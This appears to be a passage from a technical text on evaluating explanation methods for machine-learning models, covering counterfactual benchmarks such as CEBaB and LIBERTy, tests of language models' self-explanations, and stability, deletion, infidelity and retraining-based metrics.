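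## Benchmarks with hand-written and generated counterfactual texts

A concept such as an applicant's gender can show in a name, several pronouns and the mention of a women's football team, so swapping a single word would leave most of these signs in place. To test whether gender affects a hiring model, researchers instead compare the model's output on the original text with its output on a counterfactual text, in which the concept has changed. With benchmarks built from such pairs, they can directly compare edits steered by hand with variation taken from data. Which of the two performed better has depended on how the benchmark's own counterfactual texts were made.

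### The effect of a concept

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect for restaurant reviews. Suppose a diner in situation $u$ wrote the review $x_u$, in which concept $C$ (the food, say) has the value $c$. The effect of changing it to $c'$ on the model $f$ is

$$\text{ICaCE}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(C=c',\,U=u)\bigr]-f(x_u).$$

The model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class, so the effect is a list of changes. $U$ stands for everything else about the situation, and $do$ means that the concept takes the new value while the situation stays the same. The average is over the different ways the diner could have phrased the new review.

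Datasets of ordinary reviews don't contain the first term, because each diner wrote about the meal that happened. Comparing all reviews that praise the food with all reviews that criticise it would mix the effects of food and service, since restaurants with good food often have good service too. A reference effect therefore needs a second text $x'$ for the same situation, and the estimate is $f(x')-f(x)$. This is the exact change in the model's output between the two texts, but whether it is the effect of the concept depends on what else differs between them.

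| Source of the second text | What stays the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person edits the original | Most of the wording | Expensive, and depends on the editor's idea of the change |
| A language model edits the original | Most of the wording | May change too much or too little |
| A real text matched on other concepts | Whatever the matching compares | Another writer, with other differences |
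| Regeneration from a causal model | The random inputs behind the original | Someone has to invent the causal model |

### Human edits of restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit made the review praise, criticize or leave out one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept everything else unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts in total. To check the edits, they collected five more judgements per text, and in 99 percent of the edits the majority label matched the editor's goal. Crowdworkers also gave every text an overall rating from one to five stars.

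Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average. It raised the prediction of BERT, a language model trained to predict the ratings, by 1.90 stars. The same change for service raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's predictions by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT has to reproduce the 1.42-star effect, even though service had a smaller effect on the human ratings.

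Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods against these reference effects. CONEXP compares average outputs for texts with different values of the concept. S-Learner fits a simple model to the concept labels, much as LIME fits a surrogate. TCAV and ConceptSHAP are designed to identify a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to the concept. INLP and CausaLM are designed to remove the concept from that representation.

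None of the methods clearly beat a simple baseline called Approx. To estimate how better food would change the model's output, Approx finds another diner's review with the aspect labels that the edited review should have, then subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on the matched review. Approx gave the best estimates of the size of the effects and tied with INLP for the best estimates of their direction.

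The comparison was uneven because the methods received different information. Approx and S-Learner received both the change to estimate and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM received neither, and CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, not of changing it from bad to good. But Approx used no edited text, so its result shows how well a method can estimate effects from ordinary data when the concepts are few and labelled.

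### Model edits against matched reviews

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a CEBaB review and hold fixed the other concepts that could distort the comparison. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, to make such edits, using CEBaB's pairs of original and human-edited reviews. Their matching methods instead searched the real reviews that had the new value of the concept for the one most similar to the original.

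The table gives the average error (lower is better) over five explained models and 24 kinds of change. The second column averages the estimates from ten texts.

| Second text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by an encoder trained for the purpose | 0.52 | 0.46 |
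| Match on predicted labels (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so texts can be compared by comparing their lists. The best encoder here was trained on ChatGPT's edits to learn which reviews to treat as close. Matching is up to a thousand times faster than editing, so it could be worth using despite its larger error when there are many predictions to explain.

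Model edits were much more accurate than the other methods, but the reference effects came from human edits. The most accurate editor was the small model trained on the same kinds of edit. Its low error could mean that it isolates the concept well or that its edits resemble those of CEBaB's crowdworkers, and the score does not show which. Gat and colleagues also built a second benchmark, about the stance a text takes on topics such as abortion, and saw similar patterns. GPT-4 wrote the reference texts for this benchmark, so it also compares the effects of edits with the effects of other edits.

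They also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, meaning they rank two changes in the order of their true effects. The proof assumes that the approximate texts have the same average output as the true counterfactuals. Experiments are needed to check whether a particular editor's texts meet this condition.

### LIBERTy

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human editor with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determines each concept from its causes and a random draw. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses all the concepts, using a persona with invented personal details and a template for the text's structure. To make a counterfactual, the program sets one concept to a new value, recalculates the concepts that depend on it with the same random draws, and has GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona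 and template. GPT-4o always chooses its most probable next token, so random word choice adds no further variation.

In one example, an interview with a nurse, changing the nurse's gender from male to female also changes the department from psychiatry to intensive care, because department depends partly on gender in the equations.

There are three datasets of this kind, with texts of roughly 310 to 350 words:

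- Interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience workplace violence (1,317 pairs of texts).
- Posts describing symptoms, from which it predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza (932 pairs).
- Personal statements from job applications, from which it predicts the applicant's quality (998 pairs).

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training.

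They scored each estimated effect $\hat e$ against the reference effect $e$ in two ways. Error distance is the mean of three quantities used in CEBaB:

$$\|e-\hat e\|,\qquad 1-\frac{e^\top\hat e}{\|e\|\,\|\hat e\|},\qquad \bigl|\,\|e\|-\|\hat e\|\,\bigr|.$$

The first distance measures the whole difference between the true and estimated effects, the second compares only their directions, and the third compares only their sizes. Suppose the true effect on three classes is $(-0.30,\,0.10,\,0.20)$ and the estimate is $(-0.10,\,0.06,\,0.04)$. The three distances are 0.26, 0.05 and 0.25, and their mean, the error distance, is 0.19. The estimate has nearly the right direction but only a third of the right size.

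For two changes to the same text, order-faithfulness is the share of classes in which the estimated effects rank the changes in the same order as the true effects. Suppose a second change has the true effect $(-0.10,\,0.05,\,0.05)$ and the estimated effect $(-0.05,\,-0.02,\,0.07)$. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $(-0.20,\,0.05,\,0.15)$ for the true effects and $(-0.05,\,0.08,\,-0.03)$ for the estimates. The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Random signs would score about 0.5.

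| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder fine-tuned on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match on predicted concept labels (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by a general pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edit by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
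| Erasure of the concept from the model (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures are averages over the datasets and models, but those for LEACE cover only the disease data and the three trained models. The table omits the eighth method, ConceptSHAP, because it ranks concepts for a whole dataset rather than for single texts.

Model edits had roughly half the error of matching on CEBaB, but here they did worse than every form of matching. Their order-faithfulness was no better than with random signs. For Llama 3.1 on the disease data it was 0.10, far below what random guessing would give. Ties could explain this score if many edits left the model's output unchanged and the measure counted ties as disagreements.

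The reversal holds on average but not in every case. When Toker and colleagues explained GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, edits had a lower error distance than the best matching method (0.43 against 0.50) but ordered the effects slightly less well. Edits also ranked the concepts better over that dataset as a whole, scoring 0.75 against 0.64.

### Two counterfactuals for one CV

Part of the conflict between the benchmarks concerns the meaning of "changing gender". In LIBERTy's hiring data, education depends on race, age group and gender:

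$$E=\text{round}\bigl(0.4\,(R+A+G)+\varepsilon_E\bigr).$$

Here $E$ runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate, $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, and $\varepsilon_E$ is a random draw with an average of 0.35. Race and age group are also coded as numbers. Gender appears in no other equation, so it can affect the applicant's quality only through education.

A Hispanic woman aged between 33 and 44 has $R=1$ and $A=1$. With an average random draw, her education is $0.8+0.35=1.15$, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If $G$ becomes 1 and the draw stays the same, the result is 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. If the other random draws are also average, her experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates do not change.

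Suppose a screening model gives the following probabilities of a good rating (the figures are invented).

| CV | Probability |
|---|---|
| Woman, bachelor's degree (the original) | 0.40 |
| Man, bachelor's degree | 0.42 |
| Man, master's degree | 0.55 |

An editor who changes only the name and the pronouns measures the direct effect of gender, 0.02. Regeneration measures the total effect, 0.15, of which 0.13 comes through education:

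$$\underbrace{0.55-0.40}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{(0.42-0.40)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{(0.55-0.42)}_{\text{through education}}.$$

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, like the direct and indirect effects in *Causal Shapley Values*. Someone checking whether the model treats equally qualified men and women alike needs the 0.02. The 0.15 also includes the effect of a difference in schooling that arose before anyone wrote a CV. A benchmark that uses the total effect as its reference will assign the first editor an error of 0.13.

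Gemini's instructions in LIBERTy did allow for such consequences by listing the concepts that depend on the one to be changed and might need adjusting. But Gemini did not have the equations, so it could not infer that they would turn this particular bachelor's degree into a master's.

### Explaining the reversal

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB rewards methods for imitating human editors. People and language models both make small changes to an existing text, so their edits resemble each other, especially in short reviews. LIBERTy instead requires an estimate to follow the process that generated the data. Matched texts have an advantage on LIBERTy because they come from that process, whereas an editor has to guess how it works.

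The first half of this argument fits T5's success on CEBaB. The second half is harder to reconcile with LIBERTy's own results, at least if the problem is that editors miss the knock-on changes. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms have no influence on any other symptom. Removing dizziness from a post should change nothing else, which is the easiest case for an editor. Yet model edits scored worst there, with an error distance of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Approx would also miss knock-on changes, because it looks for a text in which all the other concepts are the same. In the CV example, it would hold education fixed, as the simple edit does, but it still beat Gemini's edits on average.

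GPT-4o's rewriting may matter more. In the published disease example, the only intended change is to remove slight weakness, but the new post also gains a sentence about helping patients develop coping mechanisms and rewords the passage about birdwatching. The reference effect includes the model's reaction to all of these changes. A careful editor leaves those passages alone and so cannot reproduce that effect. A matched text will not contain the same rewording, but it differs from the original throughout, so the changes it causes in the output may be closer in size to the reference effect.

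The choice of prompt mattered less. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs and chose the one that lists causes and consequences, which they described as the best. In their results, a prompt called "Fix All" did better on both measures (0.54 and 0.58, against 0.57 and 0.54, where lower is better on the first and higher on the second). Despite its name, its wording lets related concepts change. The prompt that forbade any other change did worst, with 0.59 and 0.49, which gives the causal account some support. Even the best of the four did much worse than the fine-tuned encoder.

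That encoder had its own advantage because it is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same labels as the explained models, one of which is also a DeBERTa trained on that task. The encoder can therefore find texts that the explained model treats as similar. Its error distance was 0.16 for DeBERTa, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o, while edits scored 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58. Its lead over edits shrinks from 0.34 to 0.10 as the explained model becomes less like the encoder.

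It is still unclear why an encoder trained on the prediction task did so well in LIBERTy when a similar one did no better than random matching on CEBaB. The CEBaB encoder's estimates were poor mainly in direction. An encoder trained on star ratings probably tends to match the original review with others that have the same rating, which would hide most of the effect of better food.

### A benchmark designed by people

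LIBERTy's counterfactuals follow exactly from its causal models, but people chose the causal graphs and every coefficient in those models. Random draws vary only the cases, and a language model wrote the texts. The workplace violence graph comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota, and the other two graphs draw on statistical patterns in real data.

Toker and colleagues reply that the equations need not describe the world. A faithful explanation describes the explained model, and the model's outputs on two texts are facts about it even if the texts are fictional. This defends the reference effects well but the ranking of methods less well, because a different generator could favour a different method. Edits performed best on CEBaB, whose references are edits, and texts from the reference generator performed best on LIBERTy. Testing both methods on the same texts, once against human edits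 and once against regenerated versions, would show how much of the reversal comes from the references and how much from the longer texts and different tasks.

The texts also fail to express some of the concepts. Thirteen annotators could find or infer 94.2 percent of the concept values overall, but only 84.7 percent in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. If a CV never mentions the applicant's race, changing the race can affect the explained model's output only through other concepts or incidental rewording.

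This complicates another of their findings, that GPT-4o reacts little to demographic concepts, probably because of its safety training. Changing gender in a CV moved its predicted probabilities by a total of 0.21 on average, compared with 0.37 for the effect built into the data. But GPT-4o also reacted weakly to certificates (0.23 against 0.60), which are not sensitive, and in the nurse interviews it reacted to race more strongly than any other model. Since GPT-4o was not trained on these datasets, there was no reason to expect it to reproduce their invented effects.

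### Counterfactuals for testing self-explanations

A language model can also produce a written explanation of its own answer, and counterfactuals offer a way to test it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer. The predictor then guesses how the first model will answer a related question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

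$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

For Qwen3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2 to 81.4 percent, which is about 10 of a possible 29 points, or 36 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

The choice of related questions determines what such a test can detect. Some earlier tests inserted random words into a sentence. Mayne and colleagues object that these words are often irrelevant to the answer, can make the text incoherent, and change only one thing at a time. If no sensible model would react to the inserted word, the test reveals little about why a model gave its answer.

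Editing one concept at a time has a different fault, which is that it can produce the same kind of impossible record in text that column-by-column sampling produces in tables. When Mayne and colleagues applied an existing method of this kind to medical records, it changed a patient's age to between 30 and 39 but kept the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. In employee records, it produced an executive on an entry-level salary.

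They instead take the second question from the data. They turn the records of a table into short descriptions and pair each description with that of another record that differs in at most two features. Both descriptions then come from the same dataset, and a pair can test how two features act together. The explanations helped less when the researchers allowed more features to differ, since an explanation of one case gives little information about a very different one.

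Two of the seven datasets are not quite "natural", because the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. As with realistic perturbations of tables, the effects of features that change together are hard to tell apart.

One of the clearest failures in the study came from an artificial pair. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that the car should not take active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

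Mayne and colleagues also tested counterfactuals written by a language model, using questions about social stereotypes. The scores fell to 9.4 percent for Qwen3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B, from about 35 percent for each in the main test. The source of the counterfactuals may not explain the drop, because the score for the moral dilemmas was also low, at 6 percent. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a benefit with model-written counterfactuals in a single domain, so generated counterfactuals do not always remove the benefit.

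A positive score also does not prove that the explanation describes the model's own reasons. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. For the Qwen models, the score fell only from 34.2 to 31.2 percent. Much of the gain therefore comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer, and only a few percentage points are specific to the model.

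*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from Qwen3 8B on a different mix of tasks and found that they gave predictors no advantage, although the model had scored 29 percent in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The paper suggests that the change in tasks may explain the different results.

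## Tests that perturb the input again

To judge an explanation, researchers often alter the input a second time. Some tests change the input slightly, explain both versions and compare the two explanations. Others remove the highest-ranked parts and measure how much the model's output changes. In both cases the tester has to choose how to alter the input, and that choice also affects the result. A test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that one paper may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or even fidelity.

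### Explanations of similar inputs

Repeated runs explain one input several times. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, instead compared explanations of neighbouring inputs. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2},$$

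where $e(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$. A search program looked for the worst neighbour within a distance of 0.1. It tried 200 neighbours for fast methods and only 40 for LIME and SHAP. For a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical features, where tiny changes make no sense, they compared each defendant only with similar real ones.

LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Adding slight noise to handwritten digits barely changed the predicted probability, but it sometimes greatly changed the explanations from LIME and occlusion. Perturbation-based methods were generally less stable than gradient-based ones. The search tried fewer neighbours for LIME and SHAP, but that can't explain their lower stability, because trying fewer neighbours makes a method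 look more stable.

Sampling noise might explain part of this instability. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input typically differ by 0.045. If the tester moves the input by 0.01 and draws new perturbations, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input is about 4.5, even if the target quantity hasn't changed. Moving the input by 0.001 raises the ratio to 45. Using the same random draws for both inputs would remove much of this effect. Explanations from LIME's default version for tables also jump at bin edges, where the ratio has no upper limit.

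Max-sensitivity avoids the division. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x')-e(x)\|.$$

This measure is finite whenever the attributions are bounded, and testers can estimate it by sampling neighbours. But constant attributions get a perfect score of zero on both measures.

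### When the model changes too

An explanation that changes after a small change to the input may still be correct. If a model relies on utilisation for one applicant and on a late payment for a slightly different applicant, the explanations should differ. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right standard depends on what the explanation is for. A developer debugging a model may want to see every unstable influence, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon may want only the influences that persist between similar inputs.

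Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change wherever the model's behaviour does. They start from relative input stability, which compares percentage changes:

$$\text{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\bigl\|\bigl(e(x)-e(x')\bigr)/e(x)\bigr\|}{\max\bigl(\bigl\|(x-x')/x\bigr\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}.$$

The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The measure includes only neighbours with the same predicted class as the original input. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

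Relative input stability still does not account for the model's behavior. Two other measures do, by keeping the same numerator and changing the denominator. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal activations, and relative output stability divides by the change in its logits, the raw scores behind the predicted probabilities.

Suppose that a 1 percent change in the input changes the explanation by 50 percent. Relative input stability is then 50, regardless of how the model's behaviour changes. If the activations change by 40 percent and the logits by 2 units, the measures based on activations and logits are only 1.25 and 0.25, because the model's behaviour changed as well. If the activations change by 1 percent and the logits by 0.01 units, both measures are 50, which suggests that the instability comes from the explainer.

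The output measure can still penalise a correct explanation when a model produces the same score for a different reason. The representation measure may detect this change, but it requires access to the model's internals and a choice of layer. All three measures exaggerate changes in tiny attributions, since a move from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a move from 0.2 to 0.4.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues tested seven methods on three datasets, with 50 neighbours for each of 100 records. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7 percent, on the two measures that account for the model. This fits Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues' result that averaging gradients over wider noise lowers the limit on how fast an explanation can change.

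### A credibility index for business models

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, designed a neighbour test for business data, in which small errors are common. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) adds normal noise to each numerical feature, with a standard deviation of 3 percent of its value, and leaves categories unchanged. It makes 20 such neighbours, explains each one and calculates

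$$\text{CIES}(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average over neighbours of }\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right),\qquad w_j=\frac{1/r_j}{\sum_i 1/r_i}.$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ and $r_j$ is its rank in the original explanation, so changes in the top features count most. The score is 1 if no attribution changes. With two features, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If the attributions move from (0.30, 0.10) to (0.24, 0.13), the weighted change is 0.05, the weighted size of the original is 0.233, and the score is 0.79.

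The experiments covered customer churn, German credit risk and employee departures, with 100 cases for each trained model. All models were ensembles of decision trees, for which SHAP can calculate exact Shapley values, so sampling noise did not affect the main results. The Lipschitz score in the table is $1/(1+\hat L)$, with $\hat L$ calculated over the same 20 neighbours. The last column gives the correlation between an applicant's CIES and the stability of the prediction itself.

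| Model | CIES | Same index with equal weights | Lipschitz score | Correlation with prediction stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.72 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.307 | 0.38 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.144 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.159 | 0.44 |

Random forests ranked first on every measure, but the last two models switched ranks under the Lipschitz score. CatBoost nearly matched random forests on CIES but did far worse on the Lipschitz score, which depends on the worst neighbour and gives minor features full weight.

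The correlation of 0.72 suggests that random forests have stable explanations partly because their predictions hardly change. Văduva and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a manager will distrust an inconsistent explanation whatever its cause. That is reasonable for a warning system, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether to change the model or the explainer, and CIES doesn't show which.

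They also present the rank weights as better at telling models apart, because CIES differed significantly from the equal-weight version in all 24 comparisons. But a difference between two indices doesn't show that either one separates models better. The gap between the most and least stable models is smaller with the rank weights (0.079) than with equal weights (0.133).

The models kept the same order on the churn data when the noise ranged from 1 to 10 percent, but this varied only the amount of noise, not its form. The published procedure rescales the columns before adding noise in proportion to each value. If the rescaling sets each column's average to zero, an applicant with a nearly average income gets almost no noise, and one with an extreme income gets much more. Adding the noise to the original figures would be a different test.

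### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

A deletion test removes the parts of an input in order of their attributions, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the parts in the same order, so the output should recover quickly. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use both tests on models that answer questions about images. Leaving aside a step that forces the curve never to rise, their deletion curve is

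$$r_k=\frac{f_k-f_K}{f_0-f_K},$$

where $f_k$ is the output after $k$ steps and $K$ is the number of steps. The curve runs from 1 to 0, and the area under it is the score. A lower area is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion.

The choice of fill value can reverse the result. Take the model $f=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4$ and the input $(8,5,4,3)$, whose output is 20. One explainer replaces each feature with zero, gets the attributions $(8,5,4,3)$ and ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4. Another replaces each feature with its median. If the medians are $(8,4,2,0)$, it gets $(0,1,2,3)$ and ranks the features in the opposite order. The table shows the model's output as a deletion test removes the features in each order.

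| Fill in the test | Order from | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero-fill explainer | 20, 12, 7, 3, 0 | 0.40 |
| Zero | Median-fill explainer | 20, 17, 13, 8, 0 | 0.60 |
| Median | Zero-fill explainer | 20, 20, 19, 17, 14 | 0.71 |
| Median | Median-fill explainer | 20, 17, 15, 14, 14 | 0.29 |

Each explainer wins when the test uses its own fill. Both attributions are exact, so neither explainer has made a mistake.

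*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes a variation on insertion that starts from the features an explanation selects, reveals up to $r$ more, and calculates the probability that the prediction stays the same. In one example, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same features, but this probability differed widely between the two.

Deletion uses only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, also uses the sizes of the attributions. If $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, then

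$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The first term is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the second is the change that actually occurs.

### Circularity

For infidelity, the choice of perturbation determines the best possible explanation. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives

$$\phi^*=\mathbb{E}[II^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr],$$

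provided that the inverse exists. If $I$ is normal noise with mean zero, $\phi^*$ is the average gradient, exactly the slope of the linear surrogate derived earlier. Yeh and colleagues show that tiny changes to one feature at a time make the gradient optimal. Removing one feature at a time leads to occlusion, and removing sets of features with suitable probabilities leads to Shapley values.

The earlier example of $f(x)=x^3$ at $x=1$, with a slope of 3 at the input and 6 for the wide-noise surrogate, shows how this affects a comparison. For a slope $b$ and test noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the infidelity is

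$$(b-3)^2\sigma^2-6(b-3)\sigma^4+27\sigma^4+15\sigma^6.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, the slope of 3 wins by 0.003 to 0.091. With $\sigma=1$, the slope of 6 wins by 33 to 42.

The same thing happened with images. When the test removed random squares from CIFAR-10 pictures, an explanation optimised for random squares had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP. When Yeh and colleagues used SHAP's own perturbations in the test instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

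They also found that smoothing can improve both scores. For handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the plain gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from such results that fidelity at the input conflicts with fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood, but that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

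An explainer can use the same fill as a test without that determining the result. Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, traces the influence of image patches and words through a model's written reasoning. It then rescales the image scores according to how much the response's likelihood falls when padding tokens replace the image or the question. The deletion test also replaces question words with padding, though it blurs image patches. Leaving out the rescaling raised the deletion area only from 0.187 to 0.200, while leaving out the tracing raised it to 0.273, so the shared padding can account for only a small part of VTRACE's advantage.

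### Retraining and less informative fills

Testing an explanation with a different fill from the one used to produce it avoids circularity. But the filled inputs can still be off-distribution, which can lower the model's output whether or not the removed parts mattered.

Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and test images with a mean colour, trained a new classifier on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy means that the removal took away useful information. Many popular methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients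 from many noisy copies of an image, did better.

But retraining replaces the model under study. Suppose two fields in a credit file record the same missed payment and the bank's model uses only the first. An explanation that ranks the first field highest is correct. If the tester deletes that field and retrains, the new model can learn to use the second field and be just as accurate, which makes the correct explanation look worthless. ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed parts contain that the rest of the input lacks.

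A mean-colour fill can also leak information. If an explanation marks a bird's outline, the blank region has the shape of a bird, and a retrained classifier can learn to recognise it. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this leakage strongly affects the results of such tests. Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the removed region harder to detect. ROAD made the rankings of explanation methods more consistent between tests that remove the most important pixels first and tests that remove the least important first. It also needs no retraining, which cuts computing time by up to 99 percent. A smooth fill still creates blurred patches that ordinary photographs may not contain, and it suits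 images better than tables or text.

### Generated edits

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, find the classifier's second choice for a photograph and use the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the highest-ranked 10 to 50 percent of the picture as that class. The explanation scores only if the classifier then switches to that class. A weight lowers the score if the explainer's new map highlights regions that were neither repainted nor already evidence for the second class.

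When Cohen and colleagues deleted pixels, blurred them or replaced them with a mean colour, SmoothGrad ranked first for every convolutional network they tested. When they used generated edits instead, GradCAM or FullGrad ranked first. They suspect that changing the scattered pixels SmoothGrad selects disrupts the classifier without removing the object. In their examples, even random masks that left most of the content visible changed the prediction.

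They also measured how well each test separates real explanations from random ones. The table gives the distance between the average score of the real methods and the score of a random map, with each test's scores scaled from 0 to 1.

| Fill in the test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
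| Generated edit | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

For a vision transformer, mean colour did almost as well as generated edits (0.54 against 0.57).

A test that better separates real methods from random maps may still rank the real methods in the wrong order. The generator handles scattered single pixels poorly, so the test first merges each map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. GradCAM's compact regions give the generator a large area to paint a new object in, which may favour GradCAM for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The 22 participants in one study strongly preferred the maps that the generated-edit test ranked first, but people may prefer a map that outlines the object even when the classifier relied on the background.

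### The amount of text that remains

Some tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution and blank out the embeddings of the rest. The "soft sufficiency" score is higher when the model's output stays close to the original. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that an explainer can score well just because its attributions are generally high, since the test then keeps more words.

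Huang and Chan's correction raises every attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average attribution equals a fixed share of words to keep. For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53 percent of words on average. With $\alpha=1/2$, they become 0.9 and 0.5, which keeps 70 percent on average and leaves the ranking of the words unchanged. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 percent and calculate the area under the resulting curve. The table shows results for explanations of Llama 3.1 on film reviews. Only the order of the methods can be compared between the last two columns.

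| Method | Words kept in the original test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random attributions came second in the original test and last in the corrected one. Attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two.

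The correction doesn't remove every problem. In the companion test, which removes the highly ranked words instead, random attributions on Llama still scored higher than attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent, averaged over five datasets. Most methods beat random attributions only when the test's target share was above about half. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that blanked embeddings may differ from natural text.

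### Comparisons that survive a change of test

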